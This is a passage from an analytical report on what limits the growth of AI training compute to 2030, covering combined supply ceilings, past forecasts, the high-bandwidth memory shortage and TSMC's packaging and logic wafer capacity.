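Suppose power and chips each allow a run with a median of 1e30 FLOP, and each estimate has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. That means roughly two chances in three that the true value lies between 3e29 and 3e30. If the two are independent, the chance that both exceed 1e30 is only 25%. For an even chance that both exceed some value x, each must exceed it with a probability of √0.5, or about 71%. In a normal distribution, that point is 0.545 standard deviations below the median:

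log₁₀ x = 30 − 0.545 × 0.5 ≈ 29.73, so x ≈ 5e29

Two equally uncertain limits together allow about half as much compute as either would alone. With four such limits, the median compute allowed falls to about 3e29 FLOP.

However, the inputs are correlated, because demand for AI drives investment in both power plants and chip factories. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two ceilings in the example, the median of the lower one rises from 5e29 to about 6e29, and the chance that both exceed 1e30 rises from 25% to 33%. If they are perfectly correlated, the median of the lower one is 1e30, the same as for each ceiling alone.

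Epoch modeled such links with a Gaussian copula, a standard technique that correlates variables without changing their individual distributions. Epoch set the correlation between growth in power capacity and growth in chip production at 0.5. The two ceilings are linked further because they share some assumptions, such as the length of the training run.

Epoch reasoned that developers would train for longer if power or chips were scarce, which implies a negative correlation between run length and the growth of supply. But its table gives a correlation of +0.5 for both power and chips. If the model used the positive sign, its ranges for both are somewhat too wide.

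The published ranges allow a rough check on the overall result. If each is treated as a normal distribution on a log scale and all four are independent, the median of the lowest ceiling is about 1e29 FLOP. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 2e29 FLOP, the midpoint of the range for power. On these numbers, a run of 2e29 FLOP by 2030 seems to have at most a 50% chance, whereas Epoch called it "likely". Epoch's actual distributions may have had a different shape, though.

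If the four limits are treated as independent, power is the lowest about 60% of the time, chips nearly a quarter, data about a sixth, and latency almost never. Data is sometimes the lowest despite its high median because its range is so wide.

### Feasible runs and likely runs

A ceiling is the largest run that supply would permit, whether or not anyone would pay for it. Epoch did not include money among its four limits, but it estimated that the hardware for a 2e29 FLOP run would cost around $200 billion if training took three months and about half that if it took six. Shah and colleagues accept that such a run is technically feasible, but say this is not evidence that developers will spend the money. They expect the decision to depend on whether the models trained along the way prove valuable enough.

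Company plans can change a great deal within a few years. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, OpenAI has said it will spend $600 billion on infrastructure through 2030, less than half of what it originally promised.

A forecast of actual runs has to start from what developers are likely to invest. To project how many large models developers would release through 2030, Epoch AI extrapolated both the number of models and investment in the largest run, and added conservative and aggressive scenarios.

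*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the feasibility result more like a forecast. It cites the result for the view that the largest runs can grow by roughly another 10,000 times before they reach power and other limits, and uses that growth to estimate how much AI research effort could increase over a decade. But Epoch measured its 10,000-fold increase from GPT-4, and by the time the paper came out, Grok-3 had already used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Another factor of 10,000 from Grok-3 would lead to 5e30 FLOP, which is far above Epoch's ceiling, though supply might allow it some years after 2030.

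The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that chip production could allow runs 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, or 2e30 FLOP. That is ten times Epoch's combined ceiling and at the top of Epoch's range for power. The same report projects that US power supply will support runs on the scale of 10 GW, which by the conversion above is enough for about 3e29 FLOP in six months, so the chip figure alone is a poor guide to the largest run.

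### How supply responds to shortages

Supply forecasts depend partly on expected demand, so a ceiling based on them can be too low. Utilities plan for the load that customers ask for, and TSMC expands to meet the orders it expects. Epoch used forecasts of how much power capacity would grow to estimate how much it could grow, and acknowledged that this was arguably conservative. OpenAI alone now plans to have 30 GW by 2030, as much as Epoch projected for all AI data centers in the United States.

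Shortages also raise prices, which gives suppliers a reason to expand. AI developers can afford to pay a lot more for power because it costs them much less than chips. Epoch estimated that by 2030 the power for a training run would cost about 40% as much as its chips, even if developers had to pay for new gas plants. Doubling the price of power would then raise the combined cost of power and chips by less than 30%. Epoch expected power to become the limit first, but thought it might be easier to expand than chip production because the energy industry is less concentrated and has expanded by 100 GW before.

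Higher prices do not increase supply quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that building a very large data center or power plant takes two to three. Companies therefore have until about 2028 to start projects that could relieve a shortage in 2030.

A shortage can also take chips away from training. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens from finished models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Selling these tokens helps pay for new chips, but until those chips arrive, a developer may earn more by serving customers than by enlarging its next training run.

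Developers can also change many of the proportions in which a training run uses its inputs, so that it needs less of whatever is scarce. Taking the lowest ceiling as the limit assumes that those proportions are fixed. If power is short, a developer can train for nine months instead of four and a half, which doubles the compute that the same equipment can provide. It can also spread the run over several regions, or replace old chips with ones that do more per watt. If processors are short, Nvidia can outbid phone makers for TSMC's most advanced production lines. Epoch estimated that devoting all of TSMC's leading-edge capacity to AI chips would raise the chip ceiling to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP, provided that packaging and memory production grew to match.

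Each of these changes has a drawback, such as a model that is out of date when training ends, so developers will use them only up to a point. A limit on supply is therefore more likely to make growth slower and more expensive than to stop it at a particular number of FLOP.

### The 2022 forecast of a slowdown

An earlier comparison of the compute trend with its limits gives some idea of how well such forecasts work. In January 2022, *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argued that growth in training compute was about to slow because of cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors.

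Lohn and Musser started from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute used for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5x a year. At Google's cloud prices, training GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million. If the trend continued, a single model would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021, more than the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Even if computation per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

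The trend did break. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date. If growth had continued at 11.5x a year until September 2026, the largest run would have been nearly 9,000 times the size of Astra.

But compute kept growing quickly. GPT-4 appeared 14 months after the forecast, and Astra used about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4. Lohn and Musser had expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute, and they advised policymakers to put talent ahead of computing power. That advice suits a near-halt in compute growth better than the 4x to 5x annual growth that followed. CSET kept to this view in its later *Summary of Scaling AI*, which reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be weakening.

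Their estimates for a specific model were more accurate. They guessed that GPT-4 would need at least 3.9e25 FLOP and cost about $200 million, and Epoch later estimated its compute at 2e25 FLOP. They were too worried about coordinating GPUs. One of the largest models of the time had used 4,480 GPUs, and some experts doubted that developers could spread the work over many more, but Astra later used over 100,000.

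The estimate of chip supply was far off, but in the opposite direction. Lohn and Musser assumed that 35 million AI processors reached data centers each year, while warning that this was probably too high. According to figures in Epoch's report, Nvidia, which had about 80% of the market, shipped 2.64 million data-center GPUs in 2022. The error hardly affected their conclusion because demand growing at 11.5x a year rises tenfold in 11 months, so a tenfold mistake about supply shifts the date of the limit by less than a year.

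Two years later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, was much more optimistic. It projected that private companies alone could fund growth to about a million times GPT-4's "effective compute" within expected limits on cost and hardware. Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms, so this figure is much higher than it would be for FLOP alone. The two forecasts are compatible because Lohn and Musser mainly showed that growth of 11.5x a year could not last, and slower growth can continue much longer before reaching the same limits.

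Slower growth also makes it harder to predict when training compute will reach a limit. A tenfold error in the estimated supply shifts the date by 20 months if compute grows 4x a year, and by 30 months if it grows 2.5x a year. Projections to 2030 therefore need much better estimates of memory, packaging, power and money than the 2022 forecast did.

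## High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip's speed is limited by how fast data reaches its processor. The model's parameters and intermediate results are stored in memory beside the processor, and ordinary memory would deliver them far too slowly. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, performs about 1.75e16 8-bit operations per second and reads up to 19.2 terabytes (TB) per second from memory. To run at full speed, it has to perform about 900 operations for every byte it reads. Halving the memory speed would double that requirement and leave the processor idle more of the time.

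### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM is made of DRAM, the same kind of memory used in phones and PCs, but manufacturers stack 8 or 12 thin dies (small rectangles cut from a silicon wafer) on top of each other. Copper channels through the silicon, called through-silicon vias, connect the layers to a base die at the bottom. The stack sits next to the processor on a shared layer of silicon wiring. HBM is fast mainly because this arrangement leaves room for many connections. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* gives the standard for HBM4, the newest generation, as 2,048 data lines per stack at 8 gigabits per second each, or 2 TB per second. Rubin has eight 36-gigabyte (GB) stacks and runs them slightly faster than the standard.

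Etching the vias, thinning the wafers and stacking the dies add nearly 20 steps to normal DRAM production, according to Tech Times' *SK hynix DRAM Capacity Roadmap Revealed* (2026). Each step can damage dies, and one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If 98% of layers survived stacking, for example, 85% of 8-layer stacks would work, but 78% of 12-layer stacks. The dies are also larger than ordinary DRAM dies, because the vias and the wide interface take up space.

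HBM therefore needs much more wafer area per bit. The market research firm TrendForce, in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), estimates that at the end of 2026 HBM will take 22% of the leading makers' DRAM wafers but supply only 9% of their bits. Compared with ordinary DRAM, the wafer area per bit is

(22 / 9) / (78 / 91) ≈ 2.9 times as large

The same calculation gives 2.5 for 2025 and 2.9 for 2027. TrendForce News' *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a higher figure of four.

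Three companies make nearly all HBM. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung together had 83% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron had almost all the rest, according to Gray in *Korea's Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion*. The Swiss bank UBS expects Samsung to overtake SK Hynix in 2027, shipping 41% of HBM bits compared with SK Hynix's 39%, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung poised to overtake SK hynix in HBM race*.

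### The tightest component of 2025

Until early 2025, advanced packaging limited AI chip production more than memory did. TSMC's expansion then eased the packaging shortage while demand for HBM jumped, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Newer chips carry much more HBM, with 288 GB on Nvidia's B300 compared with 141 GB on its H200. Chinese companies had also been stockpiling it, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024. New US export controls then closed the Chinese market, but American chip designers soon bought the supply that had been going to China.

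According to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026), Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon increased their combined spending on HBM from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, when they bought more than 90% of the world's HBM by value. HBM's share of AI chip component costs grew from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. These costs include processor dies, memory, packaging and boards, but not networking, cooling or buildings.

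Chip designers do not publish these figures, so Epoch AI started by estimating how many chips of each type the four companies sold, mostly by dividing revenue by estimated prices, and added the parts that Nvidia and AMD held in inventory. It then multiplied the number of chips by the HBM in each and by a price per gigabyte. For total supply, it used Micron's public estimates of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Because manufacturers need the memory at least eight weeks before a chip ships, Epoch counted supply from about November 2024 to November 2025, worth $31.6 billion. It repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible prices, yields and delays to get a margin of error.

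The result depends heavily on Micron's estimate and on the assumed price per gigabyte. Epoch estimates that the four designers spent $32 billion, slightly more than its $31.6 billion estimate for the entire market. The two figures come from separate analyses, but together they suggest the 90% share could be off by several percentage points. Epoch gives about a 5% chance that its estimate of the four designers' demand exceeds total supply in 2025. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion, since all three suppliers had effectively sold out.

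### Supply forecasts to 2030

HBM output is still growing quickly, but its growth rate falls each year. The table combines TrendForce's shares from June 2026 with its growth estimates in *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) and *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers at year-end | 18% | 22% | 30% |
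| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Growth in HBM bits over the year | over 2.3x | over 1.7x | 1.5x to 1.6x |

The growth figures for 2025 and 2026 are October 2025 forecasts of consumption, and the 2027 figure is a forecast of shipments, but the difference is small when suppliers sell everything they make. A Samsung executive expects HBM to take nearly 30% of DRAM wafers in 2027, according to 卜's *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%*. MegaObzor's *Глава SK Hynix считает, что цены на память взлетят в 2027 году* cites shipment plans for Samsung and SK Hynix that imply growth of 1.47x in 2027.

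TrendForce expects supply to fall short of demand throughout 2027. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites a Nikkei Asia report that supply will cover only about 60% of HBM demand at the end of 2027. According to the same report, memory makers need to increase output by 12% a year to close the gap but will manage only 7.5%. These growth rates probably refer to DRAM as a whole. They cannot explain a 40% shortfall, since two years of growth at 12% would yield less than 9% more output than two years at 7.5%. The 60% figure is also hard to interpret without a price, because some customers will buy less as HBM gets more expensive.

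Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports that TrendForce expects the average price to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. HBM4 would rise from at least $2.05 to between $3 and $5.50. At those prices, the 288 GB in a Rubin chip would cost $6,900 to $12,700, up from about $4,700. Such forecasts can change quickly. In October 2025, TrendForce still expected competition among the three suppliers to lower prices for the previous generation in 2026.

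SK Hynix has given the most pessimistic outlook. In July 2026, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage and that he expected the shortage to last until at least 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October, the company repeated that it could persist through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

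Suppliers gain from such statements, which encourage customers to accept high prices and sign long contracts. Kwak made his July forecast on the day of SK Hynix's Nasdaq listing, which raised $26.5 billion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes in *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* that chip suppliers and their shareholders benefit from the shortage. The head of the PC maker Acer has accused memory makers of exaggerating it to protect their margins. Reports also differ on how much SK Hynix has left to sell. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that SK Hynix's DRAM and next-generation HBM are sold out through 2029, while the company's own presentation mentions long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

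Some analysts expect the shortage to ease sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* describes a TrendForce scenario in which memory prices stabilize by mid-to-late 2027 and fall in 2028, as new factories open and demand for consumer electronics weakens. The scenario covers memory in general, so HBM could stay scarce for longer. Counterpoint Research also warns of double ordering, where customers order more than they need in the hope of getting enough. These extra orders would make demand look larger than it is and could disappear once supply improves.

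A shortage can also lead to a glut. Fortune (2026) describes a 60-year pattern in which memory companies add capacity when prices are high, the new factories open at about the same time, and prices crash. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, CSIS, 2026) lists future overcapacity among the risks of the current expansion. Overcapacity would make AI chips cheaper for a while, but suppliers that fear it may build fewer factories, which could restrict supply in 2029 and 2030.

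Forecasts for the end of the decade mostly cover DRAM as a whole. S&P Global expects DRAM capacity to rise 82% to 3.64 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, according to ChannelNews' *AI Boom Could Keep Gaming Console Prices High Until 2028*. SK Hynix has told its equipment suppliers that it plans to grow from about 550,000 wafers a month to 1 million by 2030 or 2031. Both work out to growth of roughly 15% a year, so HBM output can grow much faster only if it takes a larger share of the wafers or manufacturers fit more bits on each one.

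### How fast memory lets computing power grow

If memory limits the number of AI chips, then

**growth in new compute = growth in HBM bits × growth in computing speed per gigabyte of HBM**

The second factor depends on how designers balance processors and memory.

| Chip | HBM | 8-bit FLOP per second | Per GB | 16-bit FLOP per second | Per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (2024) | 141 GB | 2e15 | 1.4e13 | 1e15 | 7e12 |
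| B300 (2025) | 288 GB | 5e15 | 1.7e13 | 2.5e15 | 9e12 |
| Rubin (2026) | 288 GB | 1.75e16 | 6.1e13 | 4e15 | 1.4e13 |

From the H200 to the B300, memory capacity grew almost as fast as computing speed. Rubin then kept the same capacity and more than tripled 8-bit speed. Over the roughly two and a half years from the H200 to Rubin, computing speed per gigabyte of memory grew about 1.8x a year in 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.3x in 16-bit. The Rubin speeds follow from the specifications in ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*, assuming the usual two-to-one ratios between Rubin's speeds in different number formats.

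Total sales give a similar lower figure for growth in computing speed per gigabyte of HBM, averaging about 1.3x a year. New compute has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, while HBM consumption grew about 2.3x in 2025 and 1.7x in 2026, so speed per gigabyte rose about 1.1x in the first year and 1.5x in the second. Few of those chips were Rubins, so 2027 should bring a larger gain as Rubin replaces older chips. Growth of 1.8x a year until 2030 would be harder, because it would take more jumps like the one from the B300 to Rubin. Not all chip designers are economizing on memory, either. AMD's competing MI455X carries 432 GB, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*.

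A low case for growth in HBM bits, starting from the wafer forecasts, is about 1.3x a year. It assumes that DRAM wafer output grows 15% a year, HBM's share of wafers rises from 22% in 2026 to 40% in 2030, and bits per wafer stay the same. A middle case of 1.5x a year continues the lower end of the 2027 forecast. With the same growth in wafer output, the middle case would require 64% of all DRAM wafers by 2030, or 44% if bits per wafer also rose 10% a year.

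The high case comes from a Citrini Research analyst's model, which GameStar's *Schlechte Nachrichten für PC-Spieler* describes. It projects a DRAM supply of 129 exabytes (EB, a billion gigabytes) in 2030, of which 91 EB is ordinary memory. That leaves about 38 EB for HBM, compared with roughly 3.6 EB in 2026 if HBM makes up 9% of an estimated 40 EB of DRAM. HBM supply would therefore grow 1.8x a year. However, the model has capacity more than doubling to 4.8 million wafers a month, far above S&P's forecast.

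| Growth in HBM bits per year | Speed per GB grows 1.3x a year | Speed per GB grows 1.8x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low, 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.3x |
| Middle, 1.5x | 2.0x | 2.7x |
| High, 1.8x | 2.3x | 3.2x |

A middle estimate is growth of about 2.3x a year, slightly slower than the recent 2.5x. No combination comes close to the trend in training compute of 5x a year.

These growth factors still allow very large runs. The world had about 20 million H100e at the start of 2026 and, at the current pace, will add about 30 million by the end of the year. If the amount added each year then grows 1.7x, 2.3x or 3.2x annually, the stock will reach about 340 million, 640 million or 1.4 billion H100e by the end of 2029, ignoring retired chips. A six-month 8-bit training run on a fifth of that stock, at 40% utilization, would use 9e29, 1.6e30 or 4e30 FLOP. All three are well above Epoch's combined ceiling of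 2e29. A run on 1% of the stock, close to Astra's share, would fall just short of 2e29 even with the fastest growth.

### Ways around the shortage

New factories are the most direct remedy, but they cost $15 billion to $20 billion each and typically take several years to open, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. SK Hynix plans to start installing equipment at its first factory in Yongin, south of Seoul, in February 2027. It plans to add capacity for 60,000 wafers a month in each of six phases, half a year apart, and reach full output in the first half of 2030. Equipment suppliers warn that a delay in one type of machine could hold up an entire phase. Micron expects to start production in Idaho in mid-2027 and to ship AI memory from a new plant in Hiroshima by 2028, according to Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection*. Samsung is trying to open its first Yongin factory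 in the second half of 2029, one to two years earlier than planned, according to The Korea Herald's *Memory giants race to expand AI chip capacity*. Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow 50% from 2026 to 2028, or about 22% a year, which is faster than the 15% a year assumed above. If that growth continued, it would support the middle case more than the low one.

Customers are trying to speed up the expansion of memory production with their own money. Some have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines those lines need. Suppliers now ask for contracts of up to five years, with 25 to 30% paid in advance. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly for memory. But the suppliers do not seem to lack money. In October 2026 SK Hynix announced plans to return 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders,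 much of it from the sale of an investment, while spending at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026. Customer funding may persuade a supplier to take a risk it would otherwise avoid, because the customer bears part of the loss if demand falls. But it does little to shorten construction, and much of its effect is on which customers get the available memory.

Memory makers can also convert wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, losing about three bits of DRAM for each bit of HBM gained. CSIS cites estimates that data centers will use 50 to 70% of the memory chips made in 2026. If makers converted the rest to HBM, leaving nothing for phones, PCs or cars, HBM output would rise only two- to threefold. At their recent growth of 2.5x a year, AI chips would use up that increase in about nine to fourteen months. Makers also need more stacking equipment before they can turn the converted wafers into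 HBM. TrendForce expects Samsung and SK Hynix to expand their stacking capacity from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, about half the percentage growth it forecasts for advanced packaging.

HBM is not always the most profitable use of a wafer. TrendForce calculated that a common type of server memory began to earn more per wafer than HBM in early 2026, after ordinary DRAM prices rose faster than HBM prices, which suppliers set in annual contracts. AI buyers therefore have to pay more for HBM to keep suppliers from switching wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM. AI data centers also need that server memory, so outbidding phone makers frees fewer wafers for HBM than the size of the consumer market suggests. In the Citrini model, HBM demand in 2030 is about equal to supply, and almost the entire shortage falls on ordinary DRAM.

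Designers can reduce the memory in each chip faster than manufacturers can build new factories. Nvidia planned to give its next chip, Rubin Ultra, 384 GB in 12-layer stacks, but has been considering 8-layer stacks, which would reduce that to 256 GB. The same amount of HBM would then supply 50% more chips. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* reports that 8-layer stacks will probably cost 10 to 20% more per gigabit, because each stack still needs a base die. Even so, the memory for each chip would cost 20 to 27% less.

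It is unclear how far this will go. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reported in September that Nvidia was moving toward the smaller stacks. A month later, *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить?* (2026) relayed a forecast that most products based on the current Rubin would keep 12 layers. TrendForce expects 8-layer HBM4 to overtake 12-layer in the second half of 2027. The saving is also hard to repeat, and a 50% gain spread over four years adds only about 1.1x a year to growth in computing speed per gigabyte.

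### Whether training needs less memory than serving users

Pre-training probably needs less HBM per FLOP than serving users does. During training, developers commonly store about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself and the values needed to update it. For a model with 5 trillion parameters, that is 80 TB. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 288 GB each has 29,000 TB, over 300 times as much. Intermediate results and extra copies of the model take up much more space, but developers can free some of it by discarding results and recalculating them later. Training also processes many tokens at once, so the chip performs many operations with each parameter it reads.

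A chip serving users generates text one token at a time and has to read the model's active parameters for each token. For a single user with 8-bit parameters, it performs about two operations per byte read, while Rubin needs about 900 to use its full computing capacity. Serving many users at once lets the chip share each read of the parameters among them, but it also has to store a separate record of each conversation. The amount of HBM therefore limits how many users the chip can serve at once and how efficiently it runs.

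Past hardware supports this. Developers trained many leading models on the H100, which has the same processor as the H200 but only 80 GB of HBM, and so 1.8 times as much computing speed per gigabyte. Data on how companies divide memory between training and serving users are less helpful. TrendForce News cites an estimate that serving users on the large platforms will need about 1.5 EB of high-speed memory in 2026 and training about 0.5 EB. The estimate does not include the amount of computation each use involves, so it can't be used to compare their memory needs per FLOP.

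Training has also become more like serving, because generating attempts in reinforcement learning makes the same heavy demands on memory. And developers want chips that can serve customers once training ends. A chip designed only for pre-training could stretch the HBM supply further, but it would be worth less after the run.

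## Chip fabs and advanced packaging

Besides HBM, an AI chip needs processor dies and advanced packaging. The dies are made in factories called fabs. TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips and packages nearly all high-end AI chips.

### From wafer to finished chip

A fab builds circuits on a silicon wafer 300 millimeters across, one layer at a time. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it through a stencil called a mask, and then add or remove material along the pattern. A wafer of the 3-nanometer generation goes through about 70 rounds of patterning, according to Dylan Patel, who heads the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. About 20 of those rounds use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw the finest lines. The fab then tests the wafer and cuts it into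 dies. A wafer has room for only about 60 of the largest AI processor dies, and some of those will be defective.

CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, then joins the dies to their HBM. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because a failed package can ruin working dies and memory.

Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and that packaging begins about 8 weeks before. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its newer component data gives 10 weeks for logic, but counts from the day the wafer is finished. Testing and cutting then take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight. These delays hardly affect growth rates, but a packaging line that opens in November 2030 adds almost nothing to that year's chip sales.

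### Packaging capacity

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from industry reports that Epoch AI collected, except for the 2027 figure. That one comes from *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), which attributes it to market talk. Growth is calculated between midpoints.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
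|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000 to 110,000 | 1.4x |
| 2027 (reported plan) | at least 200,000 | 2.0x |

In 2024, capacity grew faster than the 30% to 100% a year that Epoch projected. Growth has stayed within that range since, and averages about 90% a year over the three years to the end of 2026.

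The packaging shortage eased in 2025 because TSMC can expand packaging faster than wafer production. Patel calls CoWoS much simpler than making the chips, and Chen reports that the equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive. The HBM shortage also limited how many chips were ready for packaging. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four largest AI chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Their share later fell to 80–85%, according to Epoch AI.

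The relief had ended by July 2026, when TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he welcomed EMIB-T, a competing method from Intel, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. By October, the company was promising enough CoWoS capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Packaging can evidently become the tightest input again whenever demand jumps, but a shortage that TSMC can relieve in about a year is unlikely to determine how fast training compute grows through 2030.

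Packages are getting larger, so the number of chips grows more slowly than the number of packaging wafers. TSMC already mass-produces packages five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing versions nine and 14 times that area, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). Computing power per packaging wafer is a better measure. If capacity rises steadily within each year, total packaging wafer output grew about 2.1x in 2025 and will grow 1.6x in 2026, or 1.8x a year on average. New compute grew about 2.5x a year, so computing power per packaging wafer rose roughly 1.4x a year. At that rate, the reported plan for 2027 would let new compute grow about 2.4x that year.

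### The slack in leading-edge logic

The supply of logic wafers was a much looser limit in 2025, because phones, PCs and other products used most of the leading-edge wafers. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers of the 3- and 5-nanometer generations were available for products shipped that year. The four AI chip designers used 12% of them, or roughly 400,000.

AI's share of wafers can grow by a factor of at most 1 / 0.12, or about eight, before AI uses the entire supply. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year while total supply grew 1.25x a year, its share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 19%, 31%, 49% and then 79% in 2029. In 2030, AI could increase its use only 1.6x, even by taking every wafer. After that, its use could grow only as fast as supply, at 1.25x a year.

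In practice, AI chips cannot take all production capacity, because data centers also need CPUs and networking chips, many of which are made on the same production lines. TSMC says AI agents are increasing demand for CPUs. Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to CPUs over AI chips because it sees CPUs as a steadier business.

TSMC also doesn't sell its capacity to the highest bidder. Wei has ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold price increases, saying customers could not survive them. Customers get more wafers mainly by committing early. According to Patel, Nvidia committed well before Google, which asked for more in late 2025 and learned that TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% extra for 2026. So AI companies willing to pay for more wafers may have to wait a year or more to get them. The shift toward AI chips is under way, though. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance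 computing, which includes AI chips and CPUs, rose 20% from the previous quarter to 66% of the total. Smartphone revenue fell 4%, to 22% of the total.

The move to 3-nanometer chips leaves less room for growth than the eightfold figure implies, because that figure treats all leading-edge wafers as interchangeable. Most AI chips sold in 2025, including Nvidia's Blackwell, belong to the 5-nanometer family, but Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium 3 use 3 nanometers. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.4 million 3-nanometer wafers worldwide in 2025, compared with 2.4 million at 5 nanometers. If all 400,000 wafers used for AI had been 3-nanometer, they would have made up 28% of the 3-nanometer supply and left room for growth of only 3.5x.

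SemiAnalysis projects that Nvidia alone will have around 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity in 2027. Production of AI chips at 3 nanometers could then grow by at most another 1.4x without new capacity. Some more capacity will become available as Apple, until recently the main user of 3-nanometer wafers, moves to 2 nanometers and TSMC converts 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer wafers. AI chips will later move to 2 nanometers too and compete with phone chips for that capacity.

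Patel goes further and says almost no capacity is left to shift from phones and PCs to AI. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figure of a 12% share for AI chips in 2025, even though it leaves out the CPUs and switches that accompany them. He is probably right about the 3-nanometer lines in 2026 and 2027, but not about leading-edge production as a whole.

### TSMC's expansion plans

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capex budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it kept that range in October. That is about 1.5 times what it spent in 2025. Between 70% and 80% of the budget is for advanced manufacturing processes, and another 10% to 20% is for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. The company has given no figure for 2027, but 张 cites an average analyst forecast of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These forecasts imply that spending will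 grow 1.2x to 1.45x over 2026. Wafer capacity will probably grow more slowly than spending, because each new generation costs more to build.

According to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), TSMC is developing 13 chipmaking and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, and expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. It had already planned three more 3-nanometer fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. In October it announced another in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028. The second Arizona fab should start high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

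Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, with a possible dip along the way, but he discounts what customers tell him. He said in July that each customer is honest about its own needs, yet "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC checks the progress of customers' data centers to make sure its chips will not end up in storage. This caution protects the company from a glut, but it also makes capacity lag demand.

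In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year for five years. With computing power per dollar improving about 1.35x a year, new compute would grow a little over 2x a year. By July, TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, expected faster growth than the company had forecast in January but declined to give a number, so the January forecast is better treated as a low estimate.

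### Lithography machines

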